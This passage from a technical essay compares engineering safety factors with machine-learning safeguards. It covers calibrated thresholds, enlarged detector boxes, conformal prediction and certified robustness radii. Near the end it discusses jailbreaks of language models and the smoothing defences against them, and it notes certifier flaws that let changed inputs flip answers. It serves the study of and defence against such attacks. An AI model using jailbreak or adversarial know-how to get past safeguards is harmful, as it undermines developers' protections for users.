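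The scheme fails when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives the person on stilts a raw score of 1 for "pedestrian" and 12 for "empty road". Softmax turns this into a pedestrian probability of about 0.000017, so the car will brake only if *k* is at least 600 or so. With a *k* that large, it would probably also brake for many bins and shadows. Each further point of lead for "empty road" multiplies the necessary *k* by *e*, about 2.7, and softmax doesn't limit the lead. In the earlier example of the grey picture, changes that few people would notice moved the lead by 5 points, which is enough to change the necessary *k* by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148, whereas an engineer might worry that a formula for steel is off by a fifth.

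Elkan describes a milder form of this in naive Bayesian classifiers, simple models that treat every clue as independent of the others. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank cases in the right order. Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment, which for the car means using labelled data to find the score that corresponds to an actual probability of 0.01. This replaces a guess about *k* with a measurement, but it doesn't help with the person on stilts, whom the network has also ranked wrongly.

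### Enlarged boxes

A car also has to know where the pedestrian is. An *object detector* is a network that draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and labels it. If the software that plans the car's path treats everything outside the boxes as free space, the car could hit a leg that sticks out of a box. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) suggested leaving the network as it is and enlarging each box it outputs.

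Enlarging a predicted box is the most literal counterpart of a safety factor in this section. The demand is the enlargement the box needs to cover its object, and the capacity is the enlargement it gets. Both are ratios of lengths, and a larger box always covers at least as much as a smaller one.

The amount of enlargement depends on how badly the predicted boxes fit the true ones. The usual measure of fit is *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

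In one dimension the boxes are intervals. If an object is 100 pixels wide and the prediction covers only its left-hand 80 pixels, the overlap is 80 / 100 = 0.8. The prediction falls 20 pixels short on the right, but the software has no information about which side is short, so it has to add 20 pixels to both. The interval grows from 80 pixels to 120, which is 1.5 times its original length.

No overlap of 0.8 needs more than that. Call the minimum overlap α and the length of the shared part *s*. The true interval is at most as long as the union, and the union is at most *s* / α. So the true interval can stick out of the shared part by at most *s* / α − *s* on either side. Adding this much to both ends of the shared part gives a length of

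*s* + 2 × (*s* / α − *s*) = (2/α − 1) × *s*

Enlarging the shared part by a factor of 2/α − 1 therefore covers the object. Enlarging the predicted interval by the same factor also covers it, because the predicted interval contains the shared part and still does after both are enlarged.

*Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same factor is right for two-dimensional boxes. The worst case is a box whose error lies entirely in one direction. Because the software enlarges both width and height, a factor of 1.5 multiplies the area by 2.25, and the factor of 3 for an overlap of 0.5 multiplies it by 9.

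They then used pictures from a driving simulator to measure how much enlargement a real detector needed. The table gives their results for the width of cars.

| Minimum overlap α | Proved factor | Largest factor needed | Average factor needed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 0.118 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.030 |

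At an overlap of 0.8, the average car has a safety factor of 1.50 / 1.04, or about 1.44, but the worst one has only about 1.04. The first row is more worrying because its largest value is ten standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve that would essentially never happen, but it happened here in fewer than a thousand pictures. A designer who had allowed for six standard deviations would have chosen a factor of 1.78 and left part of that car uncovered. The network had also trained on these pictures, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

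The path planner usually also keeps some distance from obstacles, and Schuster and colleagues show how to count this distance towards the total. A buffer of 50 centimetres on each side helps little with a large object. The widest a car can appear under German law is 7.43 metres, measured along its diagonal, and for that width the buffer reduces the necessary factor only from 3 to 2.87. If the overlap is always at least 0.9, a buffer of 82 centimetres is enough on its own.

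All of this depends on α, which the proof takes as given. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, the overlap is zero and 2/α − 1 is infinite. The paper leaves missed objects and "ghost" objects (detections of things that aren't there) to later work.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of assuming a minimum overlap, a developer can measure how far the boxes tend to fall short and set the margin accordingly. *Split conformal prediction* does this in a way that comes with a guarantee:

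1. Keep back *n* labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. These are the *calibration set*.
2. For each one, measure how far the true box sticks out of the predicted box on its worst side.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate ε. Sort the measurements from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In use, add this amount to every side of every predicted box.

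With 99 examples and a permitted failure rate of 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest measurement is 12 pixels, every box gets 12 more pixels on each side. If a new object comes from the same source as the other 99, its measurement is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that 12 pixels are enough.

This argument does not depend on a bell curve or on knowledge of how the network works. It avoids the arbitrary choice of distribution that troubles structural engineers, but it requires a lot of data. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 examples. The best rod in the first section had a calculated failure probability of about 1 in 70 million, and a developer would need about 70 million labelled pictures to match that without assuming a bell curve.

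Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, tried the method on railway signals. They took 3,414 frames from videos of 41 French railway lines, filmed from the driver's point of view, and marked the signals by hand. Then they calibrated margins for three existing detectors, aiming to cover 90 percent of signals.

They compared two kinds of margin, corresponding to the safety margin and the safety factor. An *additive* margin is a fixed number of pixels. Adding 12 pixels to each side widens the box around a distant signal from 10 pixels to 34, but widens a 200-pixel box by only 12 percent. A *multiplicative* margin is a fixed share of the box's width and height, so it adds the most pixels to nearby signals. Neither is better in general. Earlier researchers had chosen an additive margin for detecting pedestrians from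 a car because a multiplicative margin became too large to be useful around someone close to the camera.

For a detector called DiffusionDet, both kinds of margin enlarged the boxes to 1.53 times their original size on average (measured as a length, not an area) and covered 92 percent of signals. For another detector, YOLOv5m, the additive margin enlarged the boxes to only 1.35 times their size and covered 93 percent. These figures count only the signals that each detector had found, and YOLOv5m had found few, so they don't show that it is the better detector.

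### Counting the missed signals

*Conformal risk control* is a more general version that can also count the missed signals. It replaces "covered or not" with a *loss* between 0 and 1 for each picture, such as the share of signals that the boxes don't fully cover. The loss must never rise as the boxes grow. For a given margin, the developer adds up the losses of all *n* calibration pictures, adds 1 in case the next picture has the worst possible loss, and divides by *n* + 1. The developer then uses the smallest margin for which the result is at most ε. With 99 pictures and an ε of 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. The expected loss on a new picture is then at most 0.1.

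YOLOv5m and the third detector, DETR, failed this test in their original form. No margin was large enough, because a margin can't enlarge a box that the detector didn't draw. After Andéol and colleagues trained both further on railway pictures, all three detectors had a margin that was large enough, though it was not always usable. The table shows how many times larger the boxes had to be with an additive margin.

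| Requirement | DiffusionDet | YOLOv5m, retrained | DETR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of signals fully covered, in 90% of pictures | 9.8 | 26.0 | 7.7 |
| On average, 90% of a picture's signals fully covered | 3.2 | 13.1 | 3.4 |
| On average, 90% of the signals' area covered | 1.6 | 12.3 | 2.2 |

YOLOv5m has gone from best to worst. To cover the signals it missed, the software has to stretch the boxes around other signals, and a box 13 times as wide and 13 times as high has 169 times the area. The first row is so demanding partly because of a threshold effect, where having to cover one additional distant signal can greatly increase the margin.

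The guarantee in the last row is the most practical but also weaker, and 90 percent would be a poor standard for railway signals in any case. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to achieve low enough risks.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to set a decision threshold and two margins together. It first chooses how confident the detector must be for a box to count, then how much to enlarge the remaining boxes and how many labels to attach to each. A doubtful object might get the set "pedestrian or cyclist". On a standard collection of everyday photographs, with a total permitted error of 10 percent, the best versions enlarged the boxes by only about 6 percent and gave each an average of 1.04 labels.

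However, this depended on choosing well among several ways of pairing predicted boxes with real objects. The strictest version also kept 26 boxes per picture, and one pairing rule led to boxes 29 times their original size and sets of 47 labels. All of them met the same kind of guarantee, so the guarantee alone is little evidence that the output is useful.

### Guarantees that hold on average

A 90 percent guarantee is an average over all the pictures from some source. Suppose 95 percent of a car's pictures are from daytime and 5 percent are from night. If the boxes cover 94 percent of pedestrians by day and 14 percent at night, the average is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14 = 90 percent. The guarantee holds even though the boxes fail to cover 86 percent of pedestrians at night.

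A reliability index is also an average, taken over many rods, so averaging isn't a defect in itself. But the car's camera takes many pictures of each pedestrian. If failures were scattered at random, a box that was wrong in one picture would probably be right in the next, a fraction of a second later. If they are concentrated on certain people, the same 10 percent failure rate could mean that one pedestrian in ten is never properly covered.

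One remedy is to give difficult objects larger margins. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, used a detector that also estimates its uncertainty about each side of a box, and multiplied the margin by this estimate. They tested this on three collections of driving pictures. They allowed a 10 percent failure rate for each of the four sides. These failures could add up to 40 percent, so the guarantee for a whole box was only 60 percent. In practice, the fixed margins covered 72 to 75 percent of objects, while the scaled ones covered 69 to 72 percent but fitted much better. On one collection, KITTI, scaling raised the average overlap with the true box from 75 to 80 percent.

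The scaled margins mostly removed unnecessary margin from easy cases. They still rely on the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong for the objects that most need a larger margin. On the third collection, CODA, the researchers used a detector trained on different pictures, and the margins corrected noticeably fewer of its badly placed boxes. Even this was a fairly easy test, because they calibrated the margins on pictures from CODA itself. It doesn't show how well margins calibrated on one collection would work on another, where the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

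Another remedy is to calibrate each class separately, so that the margin for cyclists is based on cyclists. Ries and colleagues found that this made the boxes somewhat more efficient but hardly changed average coverage, and that margins for rare classes may be unstable because there are few examples to calibrate them on. The true class is also unknown when the car is in use, so they computed a set of likely labels and applied the largest margin belonging to any of them. A developer could treat night pictures as a separate group in the same way, but would have to think of the group first and then collect enough pictures of it.

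### Tasks with no safe direction

Enlarging a predicted box is harmless only if the systems that use it can tolerate a larger box. Suppose a parked car 2 metres wide stands 1 metre from the path of a moving car. A factor of 1.5 adds half a metre on each side, and the moving car can still pass. A factor of 3 adds 2 metres on each side, so the parked car seems to block the road and the moving car brakes. If a lorry is close behind, this needless braking may cause the crash the factor was meant to prevent. On a railway, other software may have to read the signal inside the box, and a box ten times too large might well include the signal for the next track.

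The factor *k* on a probability has the same weakness. Suppose hitting an obstacle is only 3 times as bad as braking hard in front of a lorry, so the threshold for braking is 0.25. If the network's estimate may be half the true probability, a cautious designer lowers the threshold to 0.125. If the estimate may also be twice the true probability, the same caution applied to needless braking would raise the threshold to 0.5. Either action might be right for an estimate between 0.125 and 0.5, so the designer can protect against one error only by giving up protection against the other.

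Conformal risk control assumes that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues could not meet this assumption for *precision*, the share of reported objects that are really there, because precision can go up or down as the confidence threshold rises. Replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one would meet the assumption, but this generally failed because the resulting loss was too high at every setting. Their guarantees therefore cover missed objects but not false detections.

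Several papers from 2026 relax this assumption. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss can rise, and proves guarantees for other procedures. The simplest goes through a fixed list of settings and picks the first whose average loss on the calibration set is at most ε. The guaranteed bound is then ε plus an extra term. With 101 settings and 1,000 calibration examples, the extra term is about 0.075, so a target of 0.1 gives a bound of only 0.175. With 100,000 examples, the term falls to about 0.008. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a similar rule, in which the extra term for *m* settings and *n* examples scales roughly as √(log *m* / *n*).

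These results make it possible to control a loss that counts both missed pedestrians and needless braking, but they don't make that loss small. Angelopoulos's simplest procedure requires a setting at which the loss is zero, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from the setting known in advance to be the safest and searches towards more aggressive ones. A car that is already doing 100 kilometres an hour with a lorry behind it may not have such a setting.

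### Learned models of structural strength

Structural engineers have begun to use learned models to predict how strong a part is. An error on the low side is clearly the safer one, since it only wastes some steel. Engineers can therefore reduce every prediction by a partial factor, as they do with a strength calculated from a formula.

In *Reliability-based design shear resistance of headed studs in solid slabs*, Degtyarev and Hicks (2022) studied the steel studs that hold a concrete floor to the beam beneath it. They calculated how much to reduce the predictions of several learned models so that designs would meet the reliability requirements of the European code, and they also obtained factors for American practice. *Design of concrete-filled steel tubular columns using data-driven methods* does the same for columns under American, European and Australian rules. Its models, trained on more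 than 3,200 laboratory tests, consist of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

A simplified calculation shows how such a factor arises. Suppose the predictions are right on average, the true strengths scatter around them with a standard deviation of *v* times the prediction, and the load is known exactly. If the load is a fraction *f* of the predicted strength, the reliability index is β = (1 − *f*) / *v*. For a β of 3, *f* must be 1 − 3*v*. With a scatter of 20 percent, the load may be only 40 percent of the predicted strength, which is a safety factor of 2.5. With a scatter of 10 percent the factor is 1.43, and with 5 percent it is 1.18. The main attraction of such a factor is that a more accurate model saves material at the same calculated reliability.

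The five conditions hold here about as well as they do for a rod, because the safety factor applies to the column. The network only replaces a formula, and its error is one more source of scatter.

The scatter has to come from tests that the model didn't train on, or it will look too small. The uncertainty that a model reports may also be too low. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) compares several models that predict the *knockdown factor* of thin domes, the number by which engineers multiply the theoretical buckling load to allow for small flaws in real domes. Each model also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value a stated share of the time. The neural network's ranges were accurate for stated shares up to 70 percent but too narrow for those between 75 and 85 percent. Two of the models based on decision trees gave ranges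 that were too narrow, while the hybrid model's were accurate or slightly too wide. The comparison stops at 95 percent, but a β of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 740, which is much further into the tail.

The factor also doesn't cover parts unlike those tested in the laboratory. A buckling formula contains some theory about why slender columns are weaker, so it keeps reducing the predicted strength as the column gets longer. A model made of decision trees can't continue a trend past its data. For a column more slender than any specimen, it predicts roughly the same strength as for the most slender specimens. That prediction is too high, and calibration against the existing tests won't reveal the error.

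## Certified robustness radii

A *certified radius* is a proved distance within which no change to an input alters the model's answer. If the car's network labels a picture "pedestrian" with a certified radius of 1, every picture within a distance of 1 gets the same label, including pictures no tester has thought of. A certified radius describes how much disturbance of its input the network can take, which makes it much more like the breaking force of a rod than thresholds and enlarged boxes, which add a reserve to the network's output.

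Distance here usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, change 100 pixels by about a tenth of that range each, or change 1,000 pixels by about 3 percent each.

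### Dividing the lead by the steepness

One way to get a certified radius is to divide the winning label's lead by a limit on how fast that lead can shrink. In the earlier grey picture of 10,000 pixels, "pedestrian" led by 3 points and each pixel had a weight of 0.05. Moving in the most harmful direction therefore reduces the lead by 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 points per unit of distance. If the lead shrinks no faster than this anywhere, the label can't change within a distance of 3 / 5 = 0.6.

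In general, a Lipschitz bound *L* limits how far the whole list of scores can move per unit of distance. The lead can shrink somewhat faster than that, because the winner's score can fall while the runner-up's rises, and this adds a factor of √2:

*R* = lead / (√2 × *L*)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states a version of this rule for other measures of distance.

It is hard to find an *L* that is both correct and small. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers always gives a correct *L*, but usually one that is far too large. If each of 20 layers could at most double a distance, the product would be 2²⁰, or about a million, and a lead of 3 would give a radius of 0.000002.

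*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to build every layer so that it can't increase distances. Most such layers are based on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. *L* is then at most 1 however many layers there are, and a lead of 3 gives a radius of 2.1. Training also has to reward large leads, or the certified radii will be correct but close to zero.

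A large lead is little evidence of robustness without a known *L*. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network has a lead of 10.2, but the lead falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The network with *L* = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the software that computes the radius rounds its numbers and can have bugs. According to Brau and colleagues, a formal check of one well-known certifier found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, even though changes within that distance could flip the network's answers. A common method of estimating *L* also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes *L* too small and the radius too large,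 which overstates the network's robustness.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

*Randomized smoothing* requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ chosen by the designer. The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, not to the network alone.

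Suppose there are only two labels, and the network calls a share *p* of the noisy copies "pedestrian". Someone now shifts the original picture by a distance *r*. Cohen and colleagues work out how far the share could fall, using an argument that assumes nothing about the network:

1. The noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud around it. The copies of the shifted picture form a second cloud of the same shape, a distance *r* away.
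2. The worst possible network says "pedestrian" for a share *p* of the first cloud and for as little as possible of the second.
3. To achieve this, it has to say "pedestrian" where the first cloud is densest relative to the second. With bell-curve noise, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, and it falls steadily in that direction.
4. The worst network therefore divides all possible pictures by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. It says "pedestrian" for everything on the near side, which mathematicians call a *half-space*.
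5. Measured in the direction of the shift, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share *p* of the first cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original picture. (Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* below it.)
6. From the shifted picture, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(*p*) − *r* away, so "pedestrian" now gets a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ).
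7. This is more than half as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The certified radius is therefore

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If *p* drops to 0.9, *R* falls to 0.64. With more than two labels, the designer can count all the losing labels as one and use the same formula. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone, because the worst network in step 4 would change its answer just beyond *R*.

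In practice the designer has to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies. If all *n* copies get the same label, the designer can be 99.9 percent confident only that *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so *R*/σ can't exceed about 3.8, even for a network that gives the same answer to every picture. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists results for several versions of smoothing, tested on handwritten digits with σ = 0.25. These versions certify between 69 and 97 percent of the digits at a radius of 0.75 but none at a radius of 1, because even 100,000 unanimous copies would allow a radius of only 0.25 × 3.8 = 0.95.

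### The match with the reliability index

The ratio *R*/σ has the same form as the reliability index β, which is the number of standard deviations between the average situation and failure. Here the average situation is the original picture, failure begins at the flat boundary, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. A noisy copy falls on the wrong side of the boundary with probability Φ(−*R*/σ) = 1 − *p*, just as a rod fails with probability Φ(−β).

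Structural engineers estimate the distance and calculate the probability from it. Smoothing reverses the order, starting with a measured probability. With smoothing, the designer also knows which curve is right in the tails, because the designer's own software generates the noise from a bell curve.

The Eurocode, the European standard for structural design, sets a target β of 3.8 for ordinary buildings over 50 years, which is also the highest β that 100,000 unanimous copies can show. The target for a single year is 4.7, which would require about 5.3 million copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one picture with 100,000 copies, so at that speed a β of 4.7 would take more than an hour and a half per picture.

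But β and *R*/σ measure different things. A β of 3.8 means that an ordinary building has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failing in 50 years, while an *R*/σ of 3.8 means that about 1 in 14,000 noisy copies of an input gets the wrong label. Those copies exist only in the computer, and a car never encounters them on the road. A building's designer also can't control how much wind, snow and crowds vary, whereas the designer of a smoothed network can make the noise as weak as necessary. With a σ of 0.001, almost any network would label nearly all the copies alike and reach the cap of 3.8, but the radius would be only 0.0038.

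The designer therefore can't treat a high *R*/σ as a sign of safety. The useful number is *R*, and raising σ increases *R* only while the network can still recognise the noisy pictures.

### Reliability methods with real noise

β has its usual meaning only if the noise is of a kind the component will meet in use, such as the electrical noise of the car's camera. Several researchers have applied structural reliability methods to networks with such noise. The equivalence between *R*/σ and β doesn't seem to be a standard observation in either field, but their work comes closest to it.

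Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated how often random disturbances make a network violate a requirement. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, took up the idea and drew explicitly on statistical reliability engineering. In their version, the user sets a critical probability, say 1 in 10 billion, and the method tests whether the network's probability of failure is below it.

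Plain sampling would need about 69 billion noisy pictures without a failure to show this with 99.9 percent confidence. Tit and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with a few noisy pictures and, in each round, replace the one furthest from causing a failure with a new one that is closer to causing one. Each round moves the pictures into rarer noise by an amount that theory predicts. If 69 rounds go by without a failure, the network passes. Each round takes about 50 runs of the network, so the whole test takes about 3,500.

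A failure probability of 1 in 10 billion corresponds to a β of about 6.4. In principle, the same shortcut could raise the cap on *R*/σ in smoothing well above 3.8. But the calculation assumes that each new picture is independent of the ones it came from, which is only approximately true in the simulation.

Another route is the *first-order reliability method* (FORM), a standard tool in structural engineering. FORM finds the most likely combination of loads and strengths that causes failure. It then treats the boundary of failure as flat at that point, and the distance to the point in standard deviations is β. TUM (2024), slides from the Technical University of Munich, lists this combination as a useful result of the method besides the probability.

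For a network, the most likely failure is the smallest harmful change to the picture, which is also what an attacker looks for. *Statistical Reliability ML*, a software package from the French defence and electronics company Thales, includes FORM and can use attack programs to find that change. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, instead sample heavily around the failures that attacks find. They tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on how good the attacks are and can't handle pictures as large as those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

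The smoothing proof shows that a half-space is the worst case for a given *p*. FORM uses the same flat boundary as an approximation, which can be badly wrong if there are many separate ways to fail. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) examined a digit-reading network with only two layers of 20 units each and found that the number of failure points that matter was huge. One flat boundary at a β of 4 gives a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000. A thousand of them in different directions could give up to 1 in 32.

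Protection against the worst-case change is also separate from protection against random noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that a linear classifier withstands random noise √*d* times as large as the worst-case change, where *d* is the number of pixels. For the grey picture, that is a factor of 100. The earlier random noise of 0.01 per pixel has a length of about 1, well outside the picture's certified radius of 0.6, yet the β against it is 3 / 0.05 = 60. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) found that smoothing networks did not help against random disturbances and usually made the results slightly worse, although it did improve resistance to deliberate attacks.

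### How much networks can certify today

A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the answer is stable. Earlier, the network scored the person on stilts 1 for "pedestrian" and 12 for "empty road". If that network had an *L* of 1, its wrong answer would have a certified radius of 11/√2, or 7.8, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary pedestrian. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures for which the answer is both right and certified at a given radius.

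*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for Euclidean distance. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best recent Lipschitz results in *LipNeXt*, where they trained networks with up to 2 billion weights. The table compares these results with the original smoothing results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

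| Method | Certified radius | Right and certified | Right, with or without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| | 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues, 2026) | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Smoothing has improved a lot since 2019. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. They removed most of the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, then used an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from the same set-up, with a classifier that is right on 88.6 percent of clean photographs. In its experiments, taking five votes instead of one within the procedure raised certified accuracy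 but lowered ordinary accuracy.

Lipschitz networks certify fewer pictures than randomized smoothing but need much less computation, because each certificate takes only one run of the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each photograph with smoothing, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would produce about 3,300 in that time. They could get a smoothed answer without a certificate in 0.15 seconds from 100 noisy copies, but the vote was too close to call on 12 percent of photographs.

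Hu and colleagues add that a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually up to 0.1 percent, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. This risk seems less serious than the amount of computation smoothing requires, because reducing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, with the same 100,000 copies, lowers the cap on *R*/σ only from 3.8 to 3.6.

Results are better on easier pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10. A network with 512 million weights, trained partly on artificially generated pictures, classifies 92.7 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its answers are both correct and certified for 81.7 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.14 and for 55.8 percent at 0.42. More training data helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

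If the smallest factor counts, as it does for a beam, each of these networks has a safety factor of zero because it misclassifies some undisturbed pictures. A certified radius can support a safety factor only for a particular picture.

### Language models

Smoothing with bell-curve noise doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes this point and adds that some parts of a chatbot's input, such as the template around the user's message, have to stay intact. Its method removes random parts of the text instead. The distance between two texts can be measured as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier that certifies such a distance in a single run.

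Lipschitz certificates face a different obstacle in *attention*, the operation most language models use to relate words to each other. Attention effectively multiplies parts of the input by other parts. Ordinary attention therefore has no finite *L*, just as the steepness of *x*², which is 2*x*, grows without limit as *x* grows. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite *L*, but Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with certified radii comparable to those of the older image networks.

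Much of the work on guarantees for chatbots concerns *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its formal certificate. If the model handles each copy safely with probability *a*, the binomial distribution gives the probability that it handles most of *N* copies safely. Voting improves on a single copy only when *a* is above 0.5. With 11 copies, the probability of a safe majority is about 99 percent when *a* is 0.8, 75 percent when *a* is 0.6 and 25 percent when *a* is 0.4.

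To calculate *a*, the certificate assumes that the attack stops working once *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds. In its tests, the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, with no abrupt drop to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack with *k* changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and fits the guarantee to data on two known kinds of attack.

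Both versions rest on an assumption about the demand. This is like calling a bridge safe because overloaded lorries tend to break down before they reach it. That may be true of the lorries seen so far, but it is little evidence of how much the bridge can carry. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) provides a theoretical analysis for smoothing defences in general, and the defence it proposes needs no access to the model's internals. Such an analysis gives a probability that an attack fails, so its result can't be compared with the radii for images.

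### What to divide the radius by

If the certified radius is the capacity, a safety factor also needs a demand, measured as a distance. This works well for some small disturbances, such as rounding in a camera. A camera that stores brightness in 256 steps rounds each pixel by at most half a step, or about 0.002. Across the 10,000 pixels of the grey picture, rounding shifts the image by a distance of at most 0.2, so a certified radius of 1 gives a safety factor of about 5. All five conditions hold, since both distances are on the same scale, a proof supplies the capacity, and the rounding doesn't change in response to the network.

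A safety factor can also be calculated for dead pixels, but its value depends on whether the designer measures distance or counts pixels. A dead pixel in a grey picture changes by at most 1, and *m* dead pixels change the picture by a distance of at most √*m*. A certified radius of 2.1 therefore covers four dead pixels. If the manufacturer guarantees at most one, the safety factor is 2.1 in distance and 4 in pixels. Both values are correct, so the unit should be stated with the factor.

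Weather and lighting are much bigger demands. A passing cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.05 moves the grey picture by a distance of 5, which is further than any radius in the table, though a person would hardly notice the difference. (Whether distance in pixels reflects what a picture means is a separate problem.)

Most research uses a conventional distance rather than one based on a real demand. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compares that distance with the gaps between differently labelled pictures, measured as the largest change in any single pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, so each can have a radius of at most half that, 0.106, before the two overlap. This is about 3.4 times the conventional requirement of 8/255, or 0.031. For a collection of photographed house numbers,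 where the closest pair is 0.094 apart, the ratio is only 1.5.

This ratio describes the task rather than any network, although it resembles a safety factor. It shows that a classifier could be right and stable on all these pictures, much as a table of steel strengths might show that a strong enough rod exists. Actual networks are far from this. The best CIFAR-10 result that Brau and colleagues report is 74 percent accuracy, measured under attack rather than proven, for a network trained on 300 million generated pictures. The ratio would also tend to shrink in a larger collection, since adding pictures can reduce the distance between the closest pair but never increase it.

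### When the right answer changes inside the radius

A certified radius can also be too large. Suppose a child far down the road covers nine pixels and is darker than the road by a third of the full range. The pictures with and without the child are then √(9 × 1/9) = 1 apart. If the network correctly labels the picture without the child "empty road" with a certified radius of 1.1, the proof guarantees that it will give the picture with the child the same label.

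In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed handwritten digits so that people read a different digit, but kept the changes small enough that certified networks provably gave the old answer. Certified accuracy can't reveal such errors, because it checks the label only at the centre of each certified region. A network that answers "empty road" to every picture has an infinite certified radius on all of them, and its certified accuracy is the share of pictures that show an empty road.

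The distance between classes also limits the certified radius. Among the handwritten digits that Yang and colleagues measured, the closest two images with different labels differ by 0.737 at the pixel where they differ most. No network can classify both correctly and be certified at a radius of 0.4 on each, because the two certified regions would overlap and an image in the overlap would need two labels.

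This breaks the condition of consistent direction, because a network that is too stable ignores things it should react to.

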